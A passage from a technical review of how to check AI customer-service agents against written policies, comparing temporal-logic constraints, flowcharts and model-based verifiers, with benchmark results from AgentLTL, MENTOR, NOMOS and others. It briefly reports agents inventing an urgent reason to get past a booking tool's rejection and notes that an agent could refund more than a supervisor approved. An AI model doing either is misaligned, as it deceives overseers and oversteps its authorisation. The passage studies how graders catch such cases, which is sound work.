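| Precedence of $a$ before $b$ | Yes, if $a$ happens first | Yes, if $b$ happens first |
| Response of $b$ to $a$ | No | No |

Adding variables to a formula can change the verdict. The simple formula for R1 is permanently satisfied after the first lookup, but the version that uses variables to match customers to orders stays undecided because the agent might still open another customer's order.

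R5 stays undecided throughout the coffee-machine run. If the log ended after the refund at step 7, the formula would be false. If it ended after the confirmation at step 8, the formula would be true, but the agent could still make another refund. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check constraints of this type only once the run is complete, and Soteria checks them when the task ends. *MENTOR* (2026), which also screens an agent's tool calls, requires the agent to make a closing call to end the run and blocks that call while required steps are outstanding.

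Graders have to distinguish a conversation that ended from one that was cut off. If the customer closes the chat after a refund and no confirmation email went out, the agent broke R5. If the test software reached its step limit just after the refund, the agent may have been about to send the email, so the verdict should be "undecided" rather than a violation.

### Rules that never applied

The formula $\mathsf{G}(refund \to \mathsf{F}\,confirm)$ is also true when there are no refunds, which logicians call *vacuous* satisfaction. This is correct, since an agent that never pays a refund can't fail to confirm one, but it can make a compliance rate misleading. For example, an agent that immediately transferred every customer to a colleague would satisfy R1 to R5.

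He and colleagues' results include a similar case. Of their 33 retail specifications, 29 apply only when the agent changes an order. Without Soteria's safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and it transferred the customer to a human in 23 tasks. Whenever it made no change, all 29 specifications held vacuously. Its 87.7% conformance rate therefore combines runs that followed these rules with runs where they never applied.

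Process-mining researchers call the event that triggers a constraint its *activation*, and a grader can count activations. For R5, the useful figures are the number of runs with a refund and the share of those runs in which every refund was confirmed. If none of a thousand runs contains a refund, the result for R5 should be "not tested" rather than a pass. AgentLTL's check that every name in an agent's answer appeared in a tool result has the same problem, because refusals contain no names and so always pass.

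### AgentLTL's language

AgentLTL is the most complete attempt so far to turn such constraints into a score for agents. Its formulas combine basic predicates about tool calls, the temporal operators above plus *release* (a counterpart of *until*), and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". To evaluate a quantifier, the program lists the relevant values in the trajectory, such as every file the agent opened, and checks the formula separately for each one.

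The built-in predicates cover five subjects:

- occurrence: a tool was called
- order: one tool came before another, or a list of tools appears in sequence
- arguments: a call had certain argument values
- results: a call returned a certain value
- counts: a tool was called a given number of times

Users can add their own predicates as ordinary functions.

Some of the built-in predicates are weaker than their names suggest. Before(find_customer, get_order) compares only the first occurrence of each tool, and is false if either is missing. It would flag a conversation in which no order was opened, and it would pass an agent that identified one customer and then opened five other customers' orders. As Elkoussy and Perez define them, the built-in predicates also describe the whole trajectory rather than the current step, so Called(refund) is true at every step or at none. Read literally, "globally,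 if Called(refund), then eventually Called(send_confirmation)" holds even when the confirmation came before the refund. To encode R5, a user would need a custom predicate, because custom predicates receive the current position.

### The score

A procedure in AgentLTL is a list of constraints, and constraint $k$ has a positive weight $w_k$. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the trajectory satisfies constraint $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The compliance score is then

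$$C = \frac{\sum_k s_k w_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

which is the weighted share of satisfied constraints, from 0 to 1. Suppose the shop gives R1, R3 and R4 a weight of 4 each, R2 a weight of 3, and R5 a weight of 1, for a total of 16. (R6 has no formula.) An agent that opens the order before the lookup but does everything else correctly scores $12/16 = 0.75$. An agent that only forgets the confirmation scores $15/16 \approx 0.94$. The formula doesn't determine the weights, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the choice strongly affects what the score means.

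Their own constraints come from a reference run for each task and fall into six layers. The table shows what the layers could look like for the coffee machine, with the compliant run's six tool calls as the reference.

| Layer | Weight per constraint | Constraints for the coffee machine | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, branching: the agent takes the right branch and avoids the wrong one | 2.0 | refund called, transfer_to_human not called | 2 |
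| L2, arguments taken from the prompt | 1.5 | the customer's email; the order number | 3 |
| L3, global order | 4.0 | all six calls in the reference order | 4 |
| L4, pairwise order | 3.0 | five pairs of neighbouring calls | 15 |
| L5, call counts | 3.0 | each of the six tools called exactly once | 18 |
| L6, exact arguments | 1.0 | each of the six calls made with its full arguments | 6 |

The weights add up to 48. Opening the order before the lookup breaks the global order and one pair, so that run loses 7 points and scores 0.85. Suppose another agent skips check_recall and goes straight to the supervisor, who approves the refund. R4 allows this, since an approval is enough whether or not there is a recall. But the run breaks the global order (4), two pairs (6), one count (3) and one exact-argument constraint (1), so it loses 14 points and scores 0.71, lower than the run that broke R1. With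 the shop's own rules and weights, it would score 1.

The comparison shows that the source of the constraints matters. Constraints copied from a single run penalise every departure from that run, even those the procedure permits. This is less of a problem in AgentLTL's benchmark, where the prompt gives one fixed procedure, than it would be at a returns desk.

### Results for seven models

Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark has twelve task types built from loops, branches and lists, at five levels of difficulty. The reference runs take 2 to 50 tool calls. Seven models each made 360 runs without intervention from the checker. Accuracy is the share of runs with the correct final answer, and the last two columns give the pass rates of the two ordering layers.

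| Model | Compliance | Accuracy | Global order (L3) | Pairwise order (L4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.989 | 0.622 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.686 | 0.805 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.450 | 0.603 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.292 | 0.489 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.944 | 0.153 | 0.312 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.325 | 0.111 | 0.144 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.556 | 0.119 | 0.249 |

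Models mostly chose the right tools and passed the right arguments, but made mistakes in the order. Global order was the weakest layer for every model, but the pairwise layer accounted for 55% to 77% of the weight that models lost, partly because one misplaced call can break several pairs as well as the whole sequence.

Compliance and accuracy often diverged. Across the 84 combinations of model and task type, their correlation was 0.60. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second on accuracy but fifth on compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B ranked second on compliance but sixth on accuracy.

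The severity of the ordering failures is hard to judge because the tools are synthetic. They have names like tool_a and do arithmetic on whole numbers. One returns $(3i + 5) \bmod 7 + 1$ for an input $i$. Elkoussy and Perez chose such tools so that every task has a single correct answer and a model can't guess the procedure from the tools' names. They attribute many of the ordering failures to models that batch sequential calls or skip calls. But the tools have no side effects, so a model that makes three independent arithmetic calls at once gets the same three numbers as it would by making them in order. Some of the failures behind the low L3 score are therefore probably harmless, which would help explain how DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right while rarely keeping to the reference order.

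Elkoussy and Perez say it is an open question whether their figures apply to tools that fail, return variable results or take ambiguous arguments. Customer-service tools also differ in that an agent can't undo some calls, such as issuing a refund or opening a stranger's order.

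## Flowcharts and constraints compared on the same log

A flowchart allows only the paths drawn in it, while a set of constraints allows any run that doesn't violate one of them. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, call flowchart-style models "closed" and constraint-based models "open". Two people encoding the same procedure, one as a flowchart and the other as constraints, can therefore agree about every written rule and still disagree about a run that includes a step the procedure never mentions.

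Flowcharts and constraints handle permissions differently. Suppose the shop added the sentence "the agent may check for recalls at any time". A constraint set needs no new formula, since no existing constraint forbade the check. A flowchart needs an optional recall check at every point in the conversation, and until someone adds them all, the checker fails agents for making a permitted check.

### Four runs at the returns desk

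The comparison uses the flowchart from the alignment example, which has one order of calls for each kind of refund. The constraint set contains R1 and R5 in the versions that match customers and orders, R3 as an absence constraint, and R4 as the formula that checks for an earlier recall or a fresh approval. Both encodings cover only tool calls, so they leave out R2 and R6, which all four runs obey.

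- Plain run: the six tool calls of the compliant coffee-machine run.
- Extra check: the same calls, with another check_recall between the refund and the confirmation.
- Order first: the same calls, with get_order before find_customer.
- Double refund: the plain run, after which the customer writes that the money hasn't arrived. The agent gets a second approval and a second yes, refunds another 240 dollars to the same card, and sends another confirmation.

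| Run | Flowchart | Constraints | Do R1 to R6 permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain run | pass | pass | yes |
| Extra check | fail | pass | yes |
| Order first | fail | fail (R1) | no |
| Double refund | fail | pass | yes |

The failure for the extra check is a false alarm caused by the flowchart. The agent looked something up without changing anything, and no rule prohibited the lookup.

The double refund is harder to judge. The written rules permit it, so by definition the flowchart has raised another false alarm and the constraints are faithful. But no shop wants to refund 480 dollars for a 240-dollar coffee machine. The written procedure is at fault, and it needs a new rule that refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. The flowchart caught the problem only by luck, because it would also fail an agent that properly refunded two items from one order in two payments.

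Scoring the same log both ways is therefore an easy way to find missing rules. It would also have exposed the gap in R1, since an agent that refunds 150 dollars without looking anyone up passes the constraints but fails the flowchart.

The notation doesn't determine how an encoding treats events that nobody planned for, though, so this has to be checked for each encoding. The nine-state machine from earlier gives the same four verdicts as the constraints, because any event it has no special rule for leaves its state unchanged. Di Ciccio and Montali describe the closed alternative, in which the encoder adds a trap state and sends every missing arrow there. A constraint set can be closed too. For example, AgentLTL's call-count constraints require each tool to be called exactly once, so they would fail the run with the extra check.

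### Converting a formula into a state machine

A program can convert any LTLf formula into a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. In the algorithm in De Giacomo and Vardi's *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015), each state is a set of formulas that the rest of the run still has to satisfy, and each event updates the set.

Take R5, and let $\varphi$ stand for the whole formula $\mathsf{G}(refund \to \mathsf{F}\,confirm)$. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the conversion gives two states:

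| Still to satisfy | After *refund* | After *confirm* | After anything else | Can the run end here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi$ | $\varphi,\ \mathsf{F}\,confirm$ | $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ | yes |
| $\varphi,\ \mathsf{F}\,confirm$ | $\varphi,\ \mathsf{F}\,confirm$ | $\varphi$ | $\varphi,\ \mathsf{F}\,confirm$ | no |

A refund adds the demand for a confirmation to the set, and a confirmation removes it. Another refund before the confirmation changes nothing, because the demand is already in the set. The formula $\varphi$ always stays because it applies to every later step, but it requires nothing more once the run ends. The set's two states, with and without the demand, correspond to the two values of the third digit in the nine-state machine, which recorded whether a refund still lacked its confirmation.

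The simple version of R1, $\neg open\,\mathsf{W}\,id$, gives three states. From the initial state, a lookup satisfies the rule permanently, and opening an order first leads to the trap state, where no continuation can satisfy the rule.

### How large the machine gets

Some formulas leave a choice after an event. For example, $\mathsf{F}(refund \wedge \mathsf{X}\,confirm)$ requires a confirmation immediately after at least one refund. When a refund happens, that refund could satisfy the formula, or a later one could. The algorithm keeps both possibilities, which produces a nondeterministic machine, one that can have several next states for the same event. A standard second step makes the machine deterministic by treating each set of its states as a single state.

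Each step can grow the machine exponentially. Ignoring constants, a formula of size $n$ can need up to $2^{2^n}$ states, or 256 for $n = 3$ and more than four billion for $n = 5$. According to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), formulas that use only backward-looking operators avoid one of the two exponentials. R4 can take this form if the encoder reads it from the end of the run, as a requirement that every large refund so far came after a recall or a fresh approval.

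Ordinary rules produce machines far smaller than the worst case. Di Ciccio and Montali work through four rules from a university's admissions process, such as "at most one pre-enrolment" and "no enrolment before the certificates are uploaded". Each rule alone needs three states, including one trap state. A machine that combines two of the rules has 5 states, one that combines three has 9, and one that combines all four has 13.

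Growth can still be a problem when there are many rules. With two live states per rule and a shared trap, a single machine combining $k$ rules needs at most $2^k + 1$ states, so twenty rules could need just over a million. A grader can instead run twenty three-state machines side by side, with 60 states in total. The combined machine is useful for checking properties of the whole rule set, such as whether any run can satisfy every rule.

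### What state machines can express and LTLf can't

Not every state machine can be converted to an LTLf formula, because state machines are more expressive. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) explain in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that LTLf has exactly the power of *star-free* regular expressions. These allow complement ("anything except this pattern") but not free use of the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times.

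Besides runs of even length, they give two examples of properties that LTLf can't express:

- Some condition is true after an even number of steps.
- Two conditions alternate throughout the run, where both may be true at the same step.

LTLf can't count in cycles, which a procedure might need for spot checks. Suppose the shop wants a supervisor to approve every tenth refund of the day, whatever its size, and agents may ask for approval on the others too. A state machine can check this by counting to ten and starting again, but no LTLf formula can. If agents could get approval only on every tenth refund, a formula would work, because each approved refund would mark where to start the next count.

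De Giacomo and Vardi's remedy is linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. LDLf is as expressive as state machines, and checking whether a formula is satisfiable is in the same complexity class as for LTLf.

Neither flowcharts nor constraints suit the rule needed for the double refund, because it requires adding up money. A state machine would need a separate state for every possible running total, or 24,001 states for a 240-dollar order counted in cents. A few lines of code that keep the total in a variable work better.

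### The case for flexibility

Process-modelling researchers have argued about the two styles for about two decades. In 2007, Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst presented *DECLARE*, a prototype workflow system (software that guides staff through the steps of a business process). They mainly criticised flowchart languages for pushing designers to *over-specify*. For example, if two activities must never both happen in the same case, a designer using DECLARE draws one link between them. In a flowchart, the designer has to add a decision step that chooses between the activities, decide when it happens, and write a condition for each branch, none of which was in the original requirement.

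Their running example is a hotel stay with seven activities and five rules, such as "bill every room service" and "if the guest checks out, charge the bill". Otherwise, staff may do the activities in any order. The rules leave a gap much like the double refund, because a guest who leaves without checking out never has to pay. Pesic and colleagues call this unavoidable, since software can't force an absent guest to pay. That is a fair point about software that runs the hotel, but a grader only has to flag the case, and a constraint requiring at least one charge would do that.

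The gap also qualifies a claim by Di Ciccio and Montali. In their diagram of the two styles, the flowchart misses many permitted runs, while the constraint set includes all of the flowchart's runs and no forbidden ones. The hotel and the returns desk both show that this is the best case for constraints, because a constraint set also allows any forbidden run that nobody thought to rule out.

*DECLARE* describes a tool and reports no experiment with users, so it can't show that people work better with constraints.

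### Which style people understand better

*Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages* (Fahland, Luebke and colleagues, 2009) draws on research into how programmers read code to compare imperative languages, such as flowcharts, which describe how to do something step by step, with declarative languages, which state constraints that must hold. It predicts that flowcharts make it easier to answer *sequential* questions, such as what can come immediately before a refund, and that constraints make it easier to answer *circumstantial* ones, such as what combination of events allows a case to end.

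Pichler, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages*, tested this prediction on students from Berlin and Innsbruck. They built four pairs of equivalent models, one of each pair in BPMN, a common flowchart notation, and the other in ConDec, the constraint language of DECLARE. Each student worked on two models of each style and answered four sequential and four circumstantial questions about each model. The activities had random letters for names, so students couldn't rely on knowledge of the business. Of the 28 students, 27 provided complete data.

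| Model | Questions | Mean correct (of 4) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | sequential | 3.26 | 1.91 |
| Flowchart | circumstantial | 2.87 | 2.06 |
| Constraints | sequential | 2.61 | 2.21 |
| Constraints | circumstantial | 2.44 | 2.79 |

Students did better with flowcharts on both kinds of question. Overall, they averaged 3.06 correct answers with flowcharts and 2.53 with constraints (p = 0.001), and they were faster with flowcharts (p = 0.002). The accuracy gap was somewhat smaller for circumstantial questions, as the theory suggests, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.45).

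The result probably overstates the advantage of flowcharts. The students already knew flowcharts well and had little experience with constraints, and Pichler and colleagues found signs that they were learning the constraint notation during the experiment. The sample was also small. The activities were labeled with random letters, and a reader at the returns desk, who knows what a refund is, may find constraints easier than the students did. The result is still the best reason to show a flowchart to the manager who has to approve an encoding, even if the checker runs on formulas.

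I know of no study since 2025 that encodes one agent policy both as a flowchart and as constraints and compares the verdicts, although one may exist. Dantas and colleagues sort their 38 studies by pipeline stage, when the check happens and formal grounding, not by what each encoding permits by default.

### Mixed encodings

Constraints suit rules like R1, R3, R4 and R5, which concern a few events and apply wherever those events occur. A flowchart suits a procedure defined by the order of its steps, such as a script for diagnosing a broken phone, or one where any unlisted action is a cause for concern.

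Many procedures contain both fixed sequences and loosely structured parts. Pesic and colleagues recommend DECLARE only for the loosely structured parts, because with many constraints people make mistakes more easily, users have trouble understanding the whole model, and the automata become too large. They combine it with YAWL, a flowchart-based workflow system. In their hotel example, each room goes through a fixed sequence of booking, cleaning, renting and cleaning again. The "rent" step opens a constraint model of the guest's stay, and "room service" inside that model starts another fixed sequence, from taking the order to registering it.

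Deriving constraints automatically from event logs doesn't remove the difficulty with large constraint sets. *Enhancing Declare Maps Based on Event Correlations* (Bose, Maggi and van der Aalst) reports that the first attempts to do this produced cluttered diagrams with misleading constraints. An evaluator who derived constraints from the logs of successful agent runs could easily have the same problem.

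For grading agents, the most useful mixture probably sets the default by tool. Lookups are harmless enough to permit unless a rule forbids them, although R1 shows that some lookups need a rule. Calls that change something should go to a person for review unless they are on a list of expected changes. If the grader at the returns desk keeps the constraint set and sends any second refund on the same order to a reviewer, the plain run and the run with the extra check pass, the run that opened the order first fails, and the reviewer looks at the double refund. SOPBench is similar in that its action graph allows extra lookups but its database check catches unexpected changes.

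## Tying each rule to events in the log

The formula $\neg open\,\mathsf{W}\,id$ has no definite meaning until someone grounds its two propositions by deciding which log entries make *open* and *id* true. Two evaluators who agree on the formula can still reach different verdicts if one counts any customer lookup as *id* and the other counts only a lookup that found the order's owner.

### What a log can show

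The table lists the available evidence, roughly from easiest to hardest to use.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The agent called refund | Which order, how much, and whether the money went out |
| Arguments | The agent asked for 240 dollars to go to the card ending 4410 | Whether the customer paid with that card |
| Returned result | Order 5512 belongs to customer C81 | Anything the agent never looked up |
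| Database state | Which gift cards were on the account just before the refund | What anyone said |
| Customer's message | She agreed to something | Whether she is who she claims to be |
| Agent's message | The agent described a refund and asked for a yes | Whether the description was accurate |

A program can read the first three kinds of evidence directly from an ordinary log. Checking database state requires an extra query, and interpreting messages requires something that can understand language. R6 cannot be tied to any of this evidence.

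A tool's name is not enough to tell which rule applies when the tool does several jobs. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids modifying basic economy flights but lets those passengers change cabin, and both changes go through `update_reservation_flights`. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that screens an agent's tool calls against a written policy, and measures violations with a separate hand-written checker. That checker applied the basic economy rule to every call of the tool. Ten of the 234 violations it reported in one set of runs were cabin-only changes that broke no other rule. To separate the two cases, a checker has to compare the flights in the call's arguments with those already in the reservation.

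An agent can put false information in the arguments of its tool calls. In a travel-booking task that *MENTOR* uses, staff may fly business class on short routes only for an urgent reason. When the booking tool rejected a business-class request, agents often invented an urgent reason and tried again. R4 at the returns desk has a similar weakness. An agent could get approval for 150 dollars and then refund 240, so *approved* should be true only if the order and amount in the approved request match those in the refund.

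### A tool that ignored its inputs

A tool call's results are better evidence than its arguments, provided that the tool used the arguments. This condition fails in the patient-intake domain of Amazon's SOP-Bench, where the agent runs several lookups, such as an insurance check, and passes the results to a tool called registerPatient. According to *MENTOR*, the benchmark's simulated version of this tool ignores its inputs and always returns the correct stored output for the patient. The scorer checks the tools' outputs but not their arguments, so an agent can register a patient with the wrong insurance status and still pass.

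Over five rounds of the 35 intake tasks, 68% of the passing runs by Qwen3, a small open model, contained a registration whose inputs did not match the lookups. For this reason, *MENTOR* leaves SOP-Bench out of its main results. Similarly, if a returns desk's simulated refund tool always returned "success", a checker that looked only at that result would pass a refund to a stranger's card.

### Identity: R1

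The weakest way to ground *id* is to check that the agent called find_customer, which is true even if the lookup found nobody. Kamath and colleagues use two stronger kinds of predicate. An *output* predicate refers to the result of an earlier call. A *state* predicate looks something up in the database by calling a read-only function supplied by the tools' developers. In their identity rule, an output predicate checks that the email lookup did not return the error "user not found". State predicates check that the order exists and belongs to the customer whose ID the lookup returned.

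Their system needs a state predicate for the owner because it decides before the call runs, when the agent may not yet have seen whose order it is. A grader with a finished log can read the owner from the result of get_order. At the returns desk, a match between the two customer IDs also shows that the lookup succeeded, since "not found" never equals an owner's ID.

Checking that the order exists works better for a system that blocks calls than for a grader. Suppose a customer has confirmed her identity but misreads her order number, and the agent tries to open an order that doesn't exist. Blocking the call does no harm, but recording a violation of R1 would be a false alarm. A grader should therefore make *open* true only when get_order returned an order.

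Their rule also accepts a lookup with any email address, so an agent could satisfy it with an address from outside the conversation, without the customer confirming anything. R1 is about confirming the customer's identity, so the address should also appear in one of her earlier messages. The comparison should ignore capitalization and stray spaces, as *MENTOR* does when it compares identifiers.

### Payment methods: R3

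For R3, let $r$ be a refund, $g$ an earlier get_order call for the same order, and $f$ an earlier find_customer call that returned the order's owner. The refund complies if

$$r.method = g.result.payment \;\vee\; r.method \in f.result.giftcards.$$

The second half encodes the word "already" in R3 by requiring the card to be on the list that the lookup returned. Kamath and colleagues' rule lacks this test, but the first half of their rule is sound because it uses a state predicate to compare the refund's destination with the payment method on record.

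If the agent never opened the order, the formula's $g$ doesn't exist and the log doesn't show how the customer paid. The verdict then depends on how the encoder phrased the rule. Yu and colleagues distinguish *preconditions*, which block a call unless the program has evidence that a condition holds, from *forbidden* rules, which allow a call unless the program has evidence of a problem. One of their forbidden rules looked for an argument named "recipient", but the email tool's argument was named "recipients", so the rule never blocked an email. A grader can avoid both defaults by querying the database or by reporting "no evidence" as a separate verdict.

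Queries have to reflect the database as it was when the agent acted. Kamath and colleagues record state values just before each call. If a grader queried the account a week later, a gift card the customer added after the refund would make a forbidden refund look compliant.

Even a hand-written rule for refund destinations can miss cases. Yu and colleagues audited their retail checker and found that it had passed a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. It had also passed two exchanges of an item for itself. After they added a rule for each kind of error, the measured violation rate of their unguarded agent rose from 27.7% to 30.8% of its state-changing calls.

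### Claims and acts

R2 requires the agent to state a change and get the customer's explicit yes, so the evidence of compliance is in the messages. Yu and colleagues' program takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent's statement that "the customer has approved this refund" is not evidence of approval.

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second language model to check an agent's calls, and seems stricter about what customers say. It instructs the checking model to trust only values that tool results confirm, not values that the customer claims. The two policies are compatible, because some messages report a fact and others perform an act. "I'm Ana, and I paid by gift card" reports facts that the agent can check. "Yes, go ahead" doesn't need that kind of check, because the customer consents by saying it.

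The same distinction applies to the agent. Its message is poor evidence that the customer paid by card, but it is the only possible evidence that the agent stated the change before asking for a yes. A system that ignores the agent's messages therefore can't check half of R2. Yu and colleagues' checker leaves that half out because, they say, a machine can't check whether the agent listed the details.

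### How many changes one yes covers

Suppose a customer returns a coffee machine from order 5512 and a 60-dollar kettle from order 5530. The agent has already confirmed her identity and received approval for the larger refund.

| Step | Event | One yes per change | One yes per announced batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent states both refunds and asks for a yes | | |
| 2 | Customer says yes | one yes available | both refunds covered |
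| 3 | refund, order 5512, 240 dollars | permitted; uses up the yes | permitted |
| 4 | refund, order 5530, 60 dollars | violation | permitted |

The log contains one violation in two state-changing calls on the first reading and none on the second. The first reading is easy to write as a formula, because it has the same form as the rule that every large refund needs a fresh approval:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(refund \to \mathsf{Y}(\neg refund\,\mathsf{S}\,yes)\big)$$

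The batch reading is harder to encode. Replacing the right-hand side with $\mathsf{O}\,yes$ would let one yes cover every later refund, including refunds the agent never mentioned. The encoder needs a proposition that is true only if the agent listed this particular refund and the customer agreed to the list. A person or a program then has to extract the orders, amounts and payment methods from the agent's message.

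Yu and colleagues measured how much the choice affects the violation rate. They ran gemma-4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, without any safeguard. They then applied 16 hand-written rules to its 353 state-changing calls. When each change required its own yes, 234 calls (66.3%) violated at least one rule. Under the batch reading, the rate was 36.8%, or about 130 calls. The other 104 or so were violations only because an earlier change had already used the yes. On the retail tasks, the batch reading lowered the rate from 30.8% to 13.6%.

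How a rule is read can also change a study's conclusion. When each change needed separate confirmation, the safeguard raised the share of retail runs that completed the task without a violation from 41.0% to 47.8%. Under the batch reading, the agent scored 47.1% without the safeguard, so the gain was 0.7 points, well within the margin of error.

The policies don't make clear whether the user must confirm each change separately. The retail policy requires confirmation before "any action that updates the database", which Yu and colleagues think supports one yes per change. The airline policy refers to "any actions" in the plural, which fits one yes for a batch at least as well. Yu and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of calls against the policy, and it accepted one yes for a whole announced batch.

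R2's wording ("state the change") suggests that each change needs its own yes. But the rule is presumably meant to ensure that customers know what will happen to their orders, and a yes to a clear list achieves that. The shop should ideally clarify in R2 whether one yes can cover a list. Until it does, an evaluator should report both rates.

A similar question arises when a call fails. In one airline run, the customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried to book again. Yu and colleagues' program blocked the second attempt because the first had already used the customer's confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. They argue that an agent retrying on its own can drift far from what the customer approved. That is a reasonable worry, but a grader could test for drift directly. If a retried refund has the same order, amount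 and payment method that the customer approved, flagging it would be a false alarm.

### Labelling text with a language model

*MENTOR* uses the language model only to turn text into labels, and ordinary code does the rest. Its specification declares a small set of labels for each tool that returns free text. After each call to such a tool, a model called the labeller picks one label or none. For example, if a tool describes the distance between two cities, the labeller might pick "at least 500 km", and a fixed rule then determines whether the agent may book a flight.

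The labeller also converts the initial request into an artificial tool call. A request to fly from Toronto to Chicago in business class becomes a call with fields for the origin, destination, travel class and whether the trip is urgent. The specification includes a plain-language instruction for extracting each field. Because the urgency field is filled from the request, an agent can't make the trip count as urgent later by inventing a reason.

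*MENTOR*'s appendix compares labellers on two domains of MANTRA, a benchmark by largely the same team. The labels feed a safeguard that blocks bad calls and suggests better ones. The figures below are the chances that an agent (Qwen3 or Gemma 4) using the safeguard succeeds in all three runs of a task.

| Labeller | Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 | Sneaky Sasquatch, Gemma 4 | Retail, Qwen3 | Retail, Gemma 4 |
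|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% | 39% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| Five open models without that training | 2–7% | 5–9% | 35–44% | 25–28% |

*MENTOR* concludes that small proprietary models such as GPT-4.1 mini are good enough. The results mostly support this. GPT-4.1 did better on Sneaky Sasquatch, but the two models were close on the other three domains in a wider comparison.

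The choice of labeller made little difference on the retail tasks, but a bad one greatly reduced success on Sneaky Sasquatch. With no safeguard, Qwen3 succeeded there in all five runs 33% of the time, and Gemma 4 did so 23% of the time. With an untrained open model as the labeller, neither reached 10% even on the easier standard of succeeding in all three runs. This is probably because wrong labels made the safeguard block permitted calls or require unnecessary steps.

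These figures measure the agents' success, not the accuracy of the labels, so they don't show how often a grader using the same labeller would be wrong. *MENTOR* also excludes settings where the agent talks to a person, so it doesn't test whether a small model can recognise when a customer agrees. For R2, an evaluator could ask a labeller to sort each customer reply into "agrees to everything listed", "agrees to part of it", "refuses" and "none of these", then compare a sample of the labels with human ones.

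### Matching words and reading dialogue

The simplest way to check whether a message meets a rule's condition is to search it for particular words. Kang and colleagues criticise PCAS, another system that enforces policies, because its published airline policy detects such conditions with hand-tuned keyword lists, which fail when customers phrase things differently. For example, a search for "yes" would miss the consent in "go ahead, please" and would wrongly accept "yes, but not to that card".

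Yu and colleagues report that their own word matching blocked some legitimate actions and allowed others it should have blocked. In travel tasks, one rule checked that the user had asked for a change by matching verbs such as "update" or "pay". It blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" was not on its list. In another run, it let the agent create a calendar event the user hadn't asked for, because the user had asked for an email and the rule accepted a request for any change. In office tasks, a different rule let the agent delete file 1 because the user's message contained the numeral 1, which was only a list item's number.

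Kang and colleagues use a model as the verifier instead of word lists. Before each call that would change data, the model reads the proposed call, the policy, a checklist for that tool and the dialogue so far. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with advice on what to do next. By their count, 29 of 43 requirements in the airline domain depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results.

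They also prove that a check limited to the proposed call can't do this job. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all refunds with identical arguments follow a yes, and a program has to estimate the probability that a given one does. A program that sees the conversation can always answer 0 or 1 correctly. If it sees only the call, its best answer is $q$ every time, and its average squared error is

$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q),$$

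or 0.25 if half the refunds follow a yes. No amount of computation on the call alone can reduce this error.

An experiment with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier supports this. On 26 airline tasks that required a change, with four runs each, the agent succeeded in 26% of runs when the verifier had access to the dialogue and in none when it didn't. On tasks where the agent should refuse, 99% of runs succeeded even without that access, because blocking everything is the right answer there.

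Access to the dialogue wasn't enough to make the verifier accurate. When the verifier had the policy but no checklist, the share of change-requiring tasks that the agent completed in all four runs was 8%, compared with 19% for an agent with no verifier. Adding the checklist brought that share back to 19%. It also raised the share of refusal tasks handled correctly in all four runs to 100%, from 75% with no verifier.

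Models also get facts wrong that a program would get right. Yu and colleagues compared their checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 159 calls and found 77 disagreements about the rules the checker encodes. In 30 of these, the transcript showed that Claude was wrong. For example, it decided that four bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. The checker was wrong in three cases, all because of gaps in its retail rules. Another 43 depended on how to interpret the confirmation rule, with 24 about how many changes one yes covers and 19 about whether the agent had listed the details first. The last disagreement remained unresolved.

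Yu and colleagues also tested their program against their own reimplementation of Kang and colleagues' verifier on the airline tasks. The agent succeeded in 47.6% of runs with the program and 47.2% with the verifier. It succeeded in all five runs on 32% of tasks with the program and 38% with the verifier, a difference that was not statistically significant. The verifier needed 347 extra model calls over 250 runs and made the average run 74% longer. Yu and colleagues work for the company that owns the program and have not released its code, so this comparison needs independent replication. The comparison measures task success, so it doesn't show which method is better at recognising when a user has said yes.

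For a grader that works on finished logs, repeatability matters much more than the extra time. At the returns desk, ordinary code should compare the customer IDs, amounts, dates and payment methods, and a model should label only the messages. If the evaluator stores each label with the log, the checker will always return the same verdict, and a supervisor who disputes it can see which message the model labeled as a yes.

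## Exceptions, overrides and conflicting rules

R4 requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above 200 dollars, unless the maker has recalled the item. An encoder can fold the exception into the condition of a single formula:

$$\mathsf{G}\big((large \wedge \neg\mathsf{O}\,recall) \to \mathsf{Y}(\neg large\,\mathsf{S}\,approved)\big)$$

This is equivalent to the earlier formula for R4, which had the recall on the other side of the arrow. Most problems with exceptions have little to do with time, so it helps to consider a single refund and write R4 as $large \wedge \neg recall \to approved$, where *approved* means that a supervisor approved that refund.

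### When two rules collide

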